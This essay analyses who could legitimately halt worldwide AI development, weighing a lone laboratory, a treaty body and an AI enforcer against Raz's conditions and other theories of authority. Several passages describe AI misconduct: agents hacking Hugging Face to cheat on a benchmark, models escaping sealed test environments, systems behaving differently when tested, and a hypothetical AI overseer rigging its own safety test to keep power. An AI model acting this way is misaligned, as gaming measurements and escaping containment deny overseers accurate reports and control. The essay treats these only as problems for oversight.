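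| It can make the halt hold | It finds training runs that testers have hidden, and the countries with most of the chips cooperate | Developers already evade its inspectors |
| It will stop when the reason ends | It has published the conditions for lifting the halt, and others can end its power | It once kept a power that was meant to be temporary |

An actor that claims authority only because it can coordinate developers may not need better judgment than the developers, but it needs stronger evidence that it can enforce the halt. It may then have more trouble showing that it will give up its power, because the more completely it can overpower everyone who resists the halt, the harder it is for anyone to take that power away.

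Good judgement is probably the easiest of the four to test. Before each of 50 training runs, the actor and the developer could each give a referee a sealed prediction of whether the system will do something dangerous in testing, such as breaking out of its test environment. If the actor is right 90% of the time and the developer 70%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 17 runs on average, and the actor will be right on about 13 or 14 of those. If the two were equally good judges, the actor would be right in at least 13 of 17 disagreements only about 2.5% of the time.

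But if 10% of the runs are dangerous, the test will include only about five dangerous ones. A judge that catches 80% of dangers has a one-in-three chance of catching all five, so the test could easily fail to distinguish it from a judge that catches 95%. The referee also can't include runs that ended in a global catastrophe, because there haven't been any. Developers would have to assume that an actor that predicts small harms well will also predict the worst ones well.

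Evidence about the actor's aims is useful only if a dishonest actor would find it hard to produce. Suppose half of the actors that might halt dangerous AI development are honest. If 95% of the honest ones and 90% of the dishonest ones would promise to act for everyone's benefit, the promise raises the chance that an actor is honest only from 50% to 51%. If 80% of the honest ones but only 10% of the dishonest ones would let an outside body control their enforcement tools, an actor that does this has an 89% chance of being honest.

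### Why a track record is hard to get

Developers can't judge the actor by the results of its earlier halts, in the way that someone choosing a surgeon can judge her by how her previous patients fared. Nobody has ever halted AI development worldwide, and an actor that did so would probably do it only once.

Even a successful halt might not show that the actor had been right. Programmers spent years correcting software before 1 January 2000 so that computers wouldn't misread the new date. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about how much the repairs prevented.

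Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI development carries a 20% risk of catastrophe over the next five years, which a halt would cut to 2%, and a 50% chance that it carries no risk. If the actor orders a halt and five years pass without a catastrophe, the developer should still put the chance that the danger was real at 49.5%. It has learned almost nothing, because it expected no catastrophe during a halt in either case. Researchers might learn more during the halt by checking whether developers' existing systems had dangerous abilities that earlier tests had missed.

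An actor's ordinary conduct may also be a poor guide to what it would do with decisive power. A laboratory might have kept its promises for ten years while courts, competitors and journalists could punish it for breaking them. If it could disable any chip in the world, it would have much less to fear from them and might stop keeping its promises.

Past conduct is still some evidence. A laboratory that gave up a large profit for safety when it could have taken the money secretly has shown something about its character. An organisation whose staff have refused improper orders before may find it harder to misuse a new power. But developers would be predicting how the actor would behave in a situation it has never been in.

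### How many clean trials would be enough

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often something might fail when it hasn't failed yet. After n trials without a failure, that bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

The rule gives the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

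| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers) |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

To show that it fails no more than once in 1,000 trials, an actor would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At one trial a month, this would take 250 years. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

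Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too high. If the actor makes one important decision a week for five years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the 260 decisions will.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers run an AI system 3,000 times but use only 30 scenarios, and the system always behaves the same way when they repeat a scenario. Their testing amounts to 30 independent trials, so the upper bound is about 10%.

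The trials must also be representative, meaning that they resemble the situation people care about. This is the assumption a halting actor is least likely to meet. Three thousand occasions on which it behaved well while others could stop it do not test how it would behave if nobody could stop it.

The rule is more helpful for the parts of a halt that testers can repeat. Suppose developers secretly start 30 forbidden runs in different data centres as a test, and the inspectors find them all. The inspectors probably miss no more than about 10% of such runs, which may be good enough. If cheating is worth one point more to a developer than halting, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and the inspectors catch 90% of cheats, a penalty of slightly more than 1.1 points is enough to deter cheating. Thirty trials could therefore show that the actor can enforce the halt, though even 3,000 might not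 show that it will give up its power.

### Rost on judging a more capable authority

Trials can also mislead people if the actor understands the tests better than they do. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. For example, legislators can question a central banker because they can follow the answers with their economists' help.

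Rost asks what would happen if this assumption were false. He imagines an AI system much more capable than any person or institution at most tasks of government. It holds a limited office, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers, and people can suspend or replace the system and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that the system tries to do its job.

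He judges this arrangement on six dimensions, which he draws from political theory and AI safety research, and treats each as a necessary condition:

| Dimension | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the system have a right to govern, as well as the ability? | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it justify its decisions and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
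| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs effectively contest its decisions? | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower-level institutions can't, and keep within its limits? | Fails, but better institutions might solve this |
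| Resilience | Can everything else carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might solve this |

Rost's finding on legitimacy relies on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people lack the tools to see its reasoning, which engineers may be able to build, and incomprehensible if people couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access to it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use an algorithm called COMPAS when sentencing criminals, if they were warned about its limitations. COMPAS was opaque because its developer treated it as a trade secret, but it was a simple statistical model that people could have understood. Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from kinds of thinking that people can't do.

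He also argues that safeguards which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly but still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. With a far more capable AI, all of these checks depend on whether people can evaluate what it is doing. Suppose three checks would each miss a failing authority 20% of the time. All three would miss it only 0.8% of the time if their failures were independent, but 20% of the time if they all failed for the same reason.

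Rost thinks Raz offers the most promising defence of such an authority, because people could judge it by its results without following its reasoning. But he sees two obstacles: the system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it might anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge its record. Suppose an AI system has promised to end a halt once developers' models pass a safety test, and its overseers ask it to help design the test. It could deliberately recommend one that every useful model would fail, and the halt would then continue indefinitely without the system breaking any rule. The overseers might need the system's help to discover that the test was bad.

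Rost offers a conceptual framework. He didn't build or test a system, and he doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build one. He considers only a single AI system and accepts that several, each checking the others, might do better. His conclusion also follows partly from his definitions. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when it weakens the kinds of oversight that work in existing institutions, so we should expect those kinds of oversight to fail when the gap is radical. He doesn't say how much more capable than people a system would have to be before this happened.

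People can sometimes judge the results of an actor far more capable than they are. Someone who can't understand a chess engine's moves can still see that it has won. A halt to AI development has no such clear sign of success, because five years without a disaster are almost equally likely whether or not the danger was real.

Rost's reading of Raz is only partly accurate. He writes that Raz restricts the service conception to contexts in which subjects can independently evaluate the authority's performance, and he cites *The Morality of Freedom* for the theory. The closest Raz comes to this is the knowability argument in his 2006 article, but there he doesn't mention a track record or require people to evaluate the authority's performance independently. A developer could instead rely on experts it trusted or, if the actor's authority came from coordination, check whether its rivals had stopped.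 Rost also leaves out Raz's independence condition, which means that even an excellent track record would not be enough.

These corrections don't remove the problem. Trusted experts would not help if the system could mislead them as easily as it misled everyone else. Rost is right that people need some idea of what would have happened without the actor, because the normal justification condition compares following it with not following it. His argument applies most directly to a halting actor that is itself an AI system. People could understand a coalition of states run by human officials, but the coalition could still choose the measures by which others judged it.

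### What 2026 showed about outside checks

Even AI systems that aren't superintelligent can interfere with measurements of their performance. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered other organisations' systems.

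Companies have often let outsiders test only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and that models may behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo, an evaluation group, stands to gain from closer access to AI companies, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. A similar problem would arise if outsiders examined a halting actor only on the day it announced the halt.

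Test results can also go out of date. Suppose a company's new model, unlike its last one, keeps going beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests, and the company cancels the release. The cancellation is some evidence that the company takes its tests seriously. But if a new version can behave worse than the last one, a halting actor that relies on AI can't keep using the old version's record after an upgrade.

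The actor could also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its enforcement tools are safe enough for their purpose. Critics could then see which steps had good evidence and which relied on trusting the actor.

In 2026, laboratories began to let evaluators work inside them, which was the biggest change that year. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

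Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this information and report their conclusions. A halting actor with secret evidence could also let evaluators examine it and report what they conclude.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Altman promised. By the end of November, METR's team had been inside Anthropic for about six weeks and OpenAI's agreements were two weeks old, so neither arrangement had much of a track record.

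The size of the task also limits what evaluators can find. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works in AI security, says that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A small team has to rely on a sample of the laboratory's records. If it reads a random 10% of them, and 20 records reveal a problem, it has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of those 20. If only three records reveal the problem, the chance is 27%. A small team might therefore notice that a halting actor was routinely careless but miss a secret plan mentioned in only a few documents.

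Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Tom's Guide notes that the arrangements are voluntary and that companies have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

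Employees may be afraid to help evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees think they could be fired for talking to them. A halting actor that wanted developers to trust an audit would have to protect staff who spoke to the auditors, including those who said the halt was a mistake.

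### Published criteria and outside audit

A halting actor could make it easier to know whether it qualifies by publishing its decision criteria in advance. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who govern must enable any reasonably competent member of the community to find out whether they govern legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that wants to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer selects them at random and notifies them in secret, without keeping a record. When one of them tells you to pick up some litter, neither of you can show that the constable has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

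Lazar thinks it may be enough to explain how a system makes decisions in general, without everyone having to understand every detail of each one. He also thinks rulers owe these explanations mainly to the political community that authorises them, whereas Raz's knowability condition concerns the people an authority claims to bind. A halting actor that explained itself only to AI companies might therefore meet Raz's condition but not Lazar's.

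Published criteria mainly help developers tell whether the actor will lift the halt once the reason for it ends. A promise to lift the halt when three named laboratories have passed a specified test is much easier to check than a promise to lift it "when AI is safe", which is almost useless because the actor could always deny that AI had become safe. Criteria also help people assess the actor's judgement, since experts can look for mistakes in them before the halt begins.

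Precise criteria can be wrong, though. Researchers might discover in the second year that the test misses an important danger, which would give the actor a good reason to change it, but also an excuse if it just wanted to keep its power. To guard against this, the actor could let an independent body decide on changes, and publish the reasons for each one. It should keep a few details secret, such as which data centres its inspectors will visit next, because publishing these would help people cheat.

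An outside audit can help show whether the actor has good judgement and can enforce the halt. Auditors can score its predictions, plant hidden training runs to see whether it detects them, and examine evidence that it can't publish. They can do less to show that it will keep to its stated aim. They might find a conflict of interest in its accounts, but its leaders could still form a new plan after the audit.

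The problems with evaluation in 2026 suggest that the actor shouldn't choose or pay its own auditors. If a government or an independent fund chose and paid them instead, they would have less to lose by publishing bad news. The auditors would also need to say what the actor hadn't let them check, since developers might otherwise assume they had checked everything.

### Smaller mandates, staged powers and expiry dates

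The actor could build a track record by taking on smaller tasks first. A coalition of states might spend a year inspecting data centres without the power to close them, and then enforce a three-month halt on one kind of training. Developers would learn how often its inspectors made mistakes, whether it could detect cheating, and whether it ended the short halt on time. This record would be good evidence of its judgement and its ability to enforce a halt, because the full halt would involve much the same work. It would be weaker evidence that the coalition would give up its power when it should. Even if it gave back ten small powers on time, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 26%, and a small power is less tempting to keep than a large one.

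Staged powers extend this idea by giving the actor a little more power each time it passes a review. An honest but incompetent actor will then probably fail before it can do much harm. But stages don't reveal an actor that plans to behave well until nobody can remove it. Such an actor will pass every early review, so if there is a 5% chance at the start that the actor is like this, the chance will still be at least 5% when it reaches the last stage.

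The last stage should therefore leave other people able to remove the actor. Its conduct at earlier stages would then be much better evidence, because it would never be free from the threat of removal. But anyone who can remove the actor can also undo a justified halt, and a government that wanted to restart its own training runs might try to do so. Requiring several states to agree to a removal would make this harder, although it would also make a bad actor harder to remove.

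Expiry dates are the most direct evidence of whether the actor will stop. Rost discusses the dictators of ancient Rome. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not to change it. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks the system worked while a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than those around him, lived among people who expected him to give up his powers, and would suffer if he didn't. He cites research showing that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies because the arrangements for ending the powers are weaker than those for granting them.

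Rost also describes three ways an authority's mandate can grow, and suggests a safeguard for each. People may keep giving new tasks to an authority that has done well, which a constitution can make harder. An authority may exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards, so people should agree in advance on what it may do in one. Its limits may be vague, in which case an independent body should interpret them. All three could happen during a halt. Governments might ask the actor to police cyberweapons as well. After a serious accident, the actor might close laboratories that had kept to the limit. It might also decide that adjusting an existing model counts as a new training run.

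A technical expiry date is stronger than a written one, which is only a promise if the actor keeps the ability to disable chips. The actor could build its enforcement tools so that they stop working unless an independent body supplies a new code every month. Developers could test this before the halt by having the body withhold a code and checking that the tools stopped. The test would give them evidence about how the halt would end that didn't depend on the actor's character, provided the actor had no second set of tools.

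This would work best for equipment that outsiders can inspect, such as devices that shut down the chips in a data centre. It would work badly for an actor that enforced the halt by breaking into other people's computers, because the actor would still know how to break in after the code expired.

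## The test applied to a laboratory, a treaty body and an AI system

Raz's conditions give different results for a laboratory that acts alone to halt AI development, a body that states create by treaty, and an AI system with a limited mandate to enforce a halt. A fair comparison assumes that large training runs are dangerous and that developers have most reason to stop if their rivals do. If that is false, none of the three has a good claim to authority.

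### A laboratory acting alone

Suppose a laboratory has the world's most advanced AI system. It uses the system to find every large data centre, issues the five-year halt order, and disables the chips of any developer that ignores the order. No government has asked the laboratory to do this.

The laboratory probably judges AI danger better than small developers do, because their staff have never worked with a system like the laboratory's. No one can tell whether it judges danger better than a close rival until someone compares their predictions. Nor does anyone know whether the laboratory bases its order on developers' reasons, since the order would give it five years without competition.

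A laboratory's claim that it can end the race is weak because each developer has reason to doubt that all its rivals will comply. Suppose ten developers could exceed the limit, and each independently has an 85% chance of obeying a private company that its own government has not authorised. The chance that all nine of a developer's rivals comply is 23%. In the earlier assurance game, halting was worthwhile only if that chance was at least 50%. If each developer's own government enforced the limit and compliance rose to 98%, the chance would be 83%.

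Stronger enforcement would improve this figure, but enforcement that made disobedience impossible would also weaken the laboratory's claim to authority under the normal justification condition. The laboratory therefore has to be strong enough for developers to expect one another to comply, but not so strong that their willingness to comply makes no difference. Nobody knows whether a real laboratory would meet both conditions.

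A laboratory acting alone also has a particular problem meeting the knowability condition. If it lets developers examine its plan a year in advance, they have time to hide their chips, and governments have time to seize the laboratory. If it keeps the plan secret, developers can't know that it qualifies as an authority when the order to halt arrives. It could gain some authority later by publishing its evidence, but it fails the condition at the start.

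A government could give the laboratory some standing. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that German constitutional law traces public powers back to parliament, but may let a private body use delegated powers with an explicit justification, such as its greater expertise. A laboratory with delegated powers would no longer be acting alone, though, and Germany's parliament has no power to put it in charge of developers in China.

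### A draft treaty

People have been drafting treaties to halt dangerous AI development since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium partly modelled on the treaties that restrict nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a much more detailed example in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

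The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs as large as some that companies have already carried out. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, for example. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

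Within 120 days, states would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer that kept to this number of chips outside the declared facilities could break the ban only very slowly.

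Before a training run of intermediate size, the developer would have to disclose its code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would need to approve the run in writing at the site. A technical body would keep a list of permitted training methods and could order a run to pause if the system began to show worrying abilities.

According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could match one that takes 10²⁴ today. The draft would therefore also require states to restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. To check that they did, inspectors could interview researchers and keep track of where they work.

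An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Its decisions would have to be unanimous, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

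The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had several years of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. This could take decades. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

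### How the treaty body would do on Raz's conditions

Requiring approval from two inspectors could help the treaty body meet the normal justification condition even if its inspectors are no better than developers at judging danger. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 runs are dangerous. Suppose the developer and the two inspectors each miss 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must approve a run, fewer than one dangerous run will go ahead on average, compared with 20 if developers decide alone. But there will be about 154 more needless stops, so the requirement breaks even if preventing one disaster is worth about eight needless stops.

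A hostile inspector could undermine this result. If one country's inspector blocked half of a rival country's safe runs to hold it back, needless stops would rise to about 23 for each disaster prevented. Inspectors trained in the same methods might also miss the same dangers.

The treaty body has a much better claim than the laboratory to end the race, provided the United States and China both enforce it. A Chinese developer wouldn't have to take an American company's word that it had stopped, because Chinese inspectors would be in the company's data centre. The same inspections help with knowability, but a small country with no inspectors of its own would have to rely on what the two powers told it, and both might want to hide the same thing.

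The treaty body meets the independence condition for large training runs while they remain dangerous. Its power over research is harder to assess. The treaty body could justify restricting work that would help others build dangerous systems, but the technical body could also redefine which research is too dangerous. In urgent cases, those changes would apply for 30 days before they needed the Council's approval. Whether the treaty body met the condition for research would depend on how far it extended these restrictions.

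Reasonable disagreement also remains a problem for the treaty body. The draft treaty's preamble states that superintelligence would lead to everyone's death, which many sceptics reject. A body founded on that belief would not be an impartial judge of whether to halt AI development. However, states could debate the question before signing and could refuse to join, whereas the laboratory would have decided it for everyone.

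### Whether the treaty binds states and companies

Most of the draft's rules apply to states, which must each ban large training runs on their own territory, so these rules reach developers only through their governments. An order to pause a particular run is different because the technical body issues it in its own name.

John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher, applies Raz's conditions to international law in *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2010). On this approach, a treaty's authority is likely to be piecemeal, so the treaty might bind some states and not others, or bind one state on chips but not on research. A state's signature alone would not give the treaty authority, because following it must also help the state act on the reasons that apply to it. The value of a state governing itself would count under the independence condition.

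It is not obvious what a state's reasons are, though, a question Scherz raises in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* about applying Raz to international institutions. A country whose AI industry is about to overtake its rivals would lose more than most by stopping. The treaty may demand too much of that country if only its citizens' interests count, but if everyone's interests count, as Raz's view of reasons suggests, its loss may be small compared with the reduced danger to the rest of the world. A dictator's wish to stay in power would not count on either view.

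### Buchanan and Keohane's alternative

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a different standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They think that the consent of states is too weak a test, since many governments are themselves illegitimate, and that worldwide democracy is too demanding, since it doesn't exist and won't soon. Their standard has three parts:

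- **Consent:** democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should keep consenting to the institution. This is normally necessary but never sufficient.
- **Conduct:** the institution should not persist in violating basic human rights. It should do about as much good as any feasible alternative, and its actions should match its stated procedures and aims.
- **Openness:** it should give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and let them challenge its goals and whom it answers to.

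They treat the requirements about conduct as strengthening or weakening an institution's claim. An institution that fails one of these requirements might still be legitimate, for example, if the alternatives were bad enough. Openness helps outsiders judge an institution when they can't check its conduct directly. Similarly, someone buying a used car can reasonably suspect a fault if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

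The laboratory fails on consent and, if it plans in secret, on openness. The draft treaty also does worse on these standards than on Raz's conditions. Other democracies could sign it, but they would have no vote unless they joined the Council, and they would lose access to AI chips if they refused to sign. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states hardly join the World Trade Organization voluntarily, because they lose so much by staying out.

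Another weakness is that the treaty body would answer mainly to the Council's members. They would pay for it, hold all the vetoes and receive its reports on research, much of which would be confidential. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar complaint about the World Bank, which they say has traditionally been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. The treaty body could improve by publishing the reasons for the limits it sets and letting outside scientists and other governments challenge them.

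Even an institution that met Buchanan and Keohane's standard might not have all the authority a halting actor claims. They say a legitimate institution gives people moral reasons to comply with its rules, or at least not to interfere. They don't require it to create a duty to obey or to have a right to use force, because global institutions generally don't coerce people. A body that disables chips would need further justification.

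### Where the treaty body's advantage comes from

To see how much the treaty body's advantage depends on consent, suppose the United States and China impose the draft's limits on the whole world without inviting any other country to sign. Everyone complies, and the inspections and published evidence are as good as they would be under the treaty. A developer in Brazil would do as well by following the limits as it would have under a treaty Brazil had signed. Raz's conditions would therefore give the same result, but Buchanan and Keohane would object that Brazil had not consented.

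If the laboratory stopped its own large training runs, admitted inspectors from rival countries, and somehow persuaded every developer that the others would obey, it would meet Raz's conditions about as well as the treaty body does. But nobody would have chosen it, and no government could remove it.

If a laboratory and a treaty body were equally effective and open, the treaty body's remaining advantage would be consent and fair procedure, which Raz treats as secondary. But they are unlikely to be equal. Governments control the territory where data centres stand, rival states have a motive to check one another, and a treaty can work without taking anyone by surprise. Raz's conditions therefore explain most of why a treaty body would be better in practice, though they don't fully explain what would still be wrong with a laboratory that matched it.

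### Whether an AI system can hold authority

Suppose the treaty body uses an AI system to monitor data centres. If the system only reports suspicious runs to human inspectors, it is an adviser and the inspectors keep the authority. But if they accept 1,000 recommendations in a row without checking any, the system is in effect making the decisions.

The harder case is a system that orders developers to stop and disables their chips if they refuse. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, ask whether AI can create law. One of their examples is a law that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted in 2023. ChatGPT had written the whole text from a councilman's 49-word prompt. Rabanos and Spaić argue that such systems write legal texts without intending anything, and conclude that law doesn't need an intention behind it.

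Even if they are right, ChatGPT had no authority over the people of Porto Alegre. Its text became law because the council adopted it. A system that enforces a limit set by the treaty body is like a traffic light. Drivers have to stop at a red light, but they owe obedience to the road authority that installed it.

The comparison works less well if the system sets the limit itself. According to Rabanos and Spaić, Raz thinks that anything claiming authority must be able to communicate directives that people can identify without weighing the reasons for them again. An AI system could easily meet this requirement by telling a developer to stop a particular run by noon. But on Kirby's reading of the dependence thesis, it would also have to try to weigh developers' reasons, and it is unclear whether a system without intentions can try to do anything. On Placani's reading, only the normal justification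 and independence conditions are necessary, so an AI system could in principle hold authority. It would still face the objections from standing, including Adams's requirement that whoever commands accept responsibility for what follows.

A mandate for the system can also give power to the company that builds it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that when courts began to use the COMPAS algorithm, its maker gained influence over detention decisions that had belonged to the state. A leading laboratory that built the treaty body's system might gain similar influence over its competitors.

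The choice of system can also settle moral questions without anyone noticing. Engel tested four language models on dilemmas in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. In two of the three dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to intervene, while the other three models were quite willing. A treaty body that let a model decide how many needless stops to accept to prevent one disaster might get a different answer from each supplier. The body should therefore make that decision itself and use the system only to find runs that break the rules.

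Hidden test runs could show whether the system did that job well, unless the system could also influence how people measured its success, as Rost fears.

### The three actors compared

The table assumes that the United States and China have joined the treaty, and that the AI system gives orders on the treaty body's behalf.

| Condition | Laboratory acting alone | Treaty body | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
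| **Dependence thesis** | Unknown: it gains if its rivals stop | Unknown: its limits bind its founders, but they could misuse their vetoes | Unknown: it may be unable to weigh reasons |
| **Better judgement** | Met for small developers; unknown for close rivals | Met if inspectors are fair and missed dangers are bad enough | Unknown until tested |
| **Ending the race** | Unknown: developers may not expect one another to obey | Met if both powers enforce the limits | Met only with the treaty body's backing |
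| **Independence condition** | Met for large runs over five years | Met for large runs while they are dangerous; unknown for research | Met for enforcing a justified limit |
| **Consent or standing** | Failed: nobody gave it the role | Met for states that join freely; unknown for others | Failed in its own right; it can only act for the treaty body |
| **Reasonable disagreement** | Failed: it decided the question alone | Unknown: states can debate before joining, but the treaty assumes extreme danger | Failed if the model's own values settle hard cases |
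| **Knowability** | Failed at the start, because it relies on surprise | Met for states with inspectors; unknown for others | Met if people can check its findings; otherwise failed |

### Common errors

People who assess a halting actor could easily make these mistakes:

- Inferring authority from good judgement or good results. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy".
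- Treating public acceptance as proof. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came to light.
- Confusing a fair rule with a right to make it. A laboratory might apply the same limit to every company, including itself, without having any right to set one.
- Comparing the actor only with an uncontrolled race when a better alternative is available.
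- Giving one verdict for every developer, although authority is usually piecemeal.
- Assuming that people who want a say care only about fairness. In an experiment that Engel describes, participants paid for influence over which charity received their taxes. Most expected other people to choose charities they liked too, so he concluded that they mainly wanted influence to get the result they preferred. A developer that demands a vote on the limit may likewise just want a higher limit.
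- Counting "unknown" as "met" because the danger is urgent. Urgency isn't evidence that the actor has passed the test.
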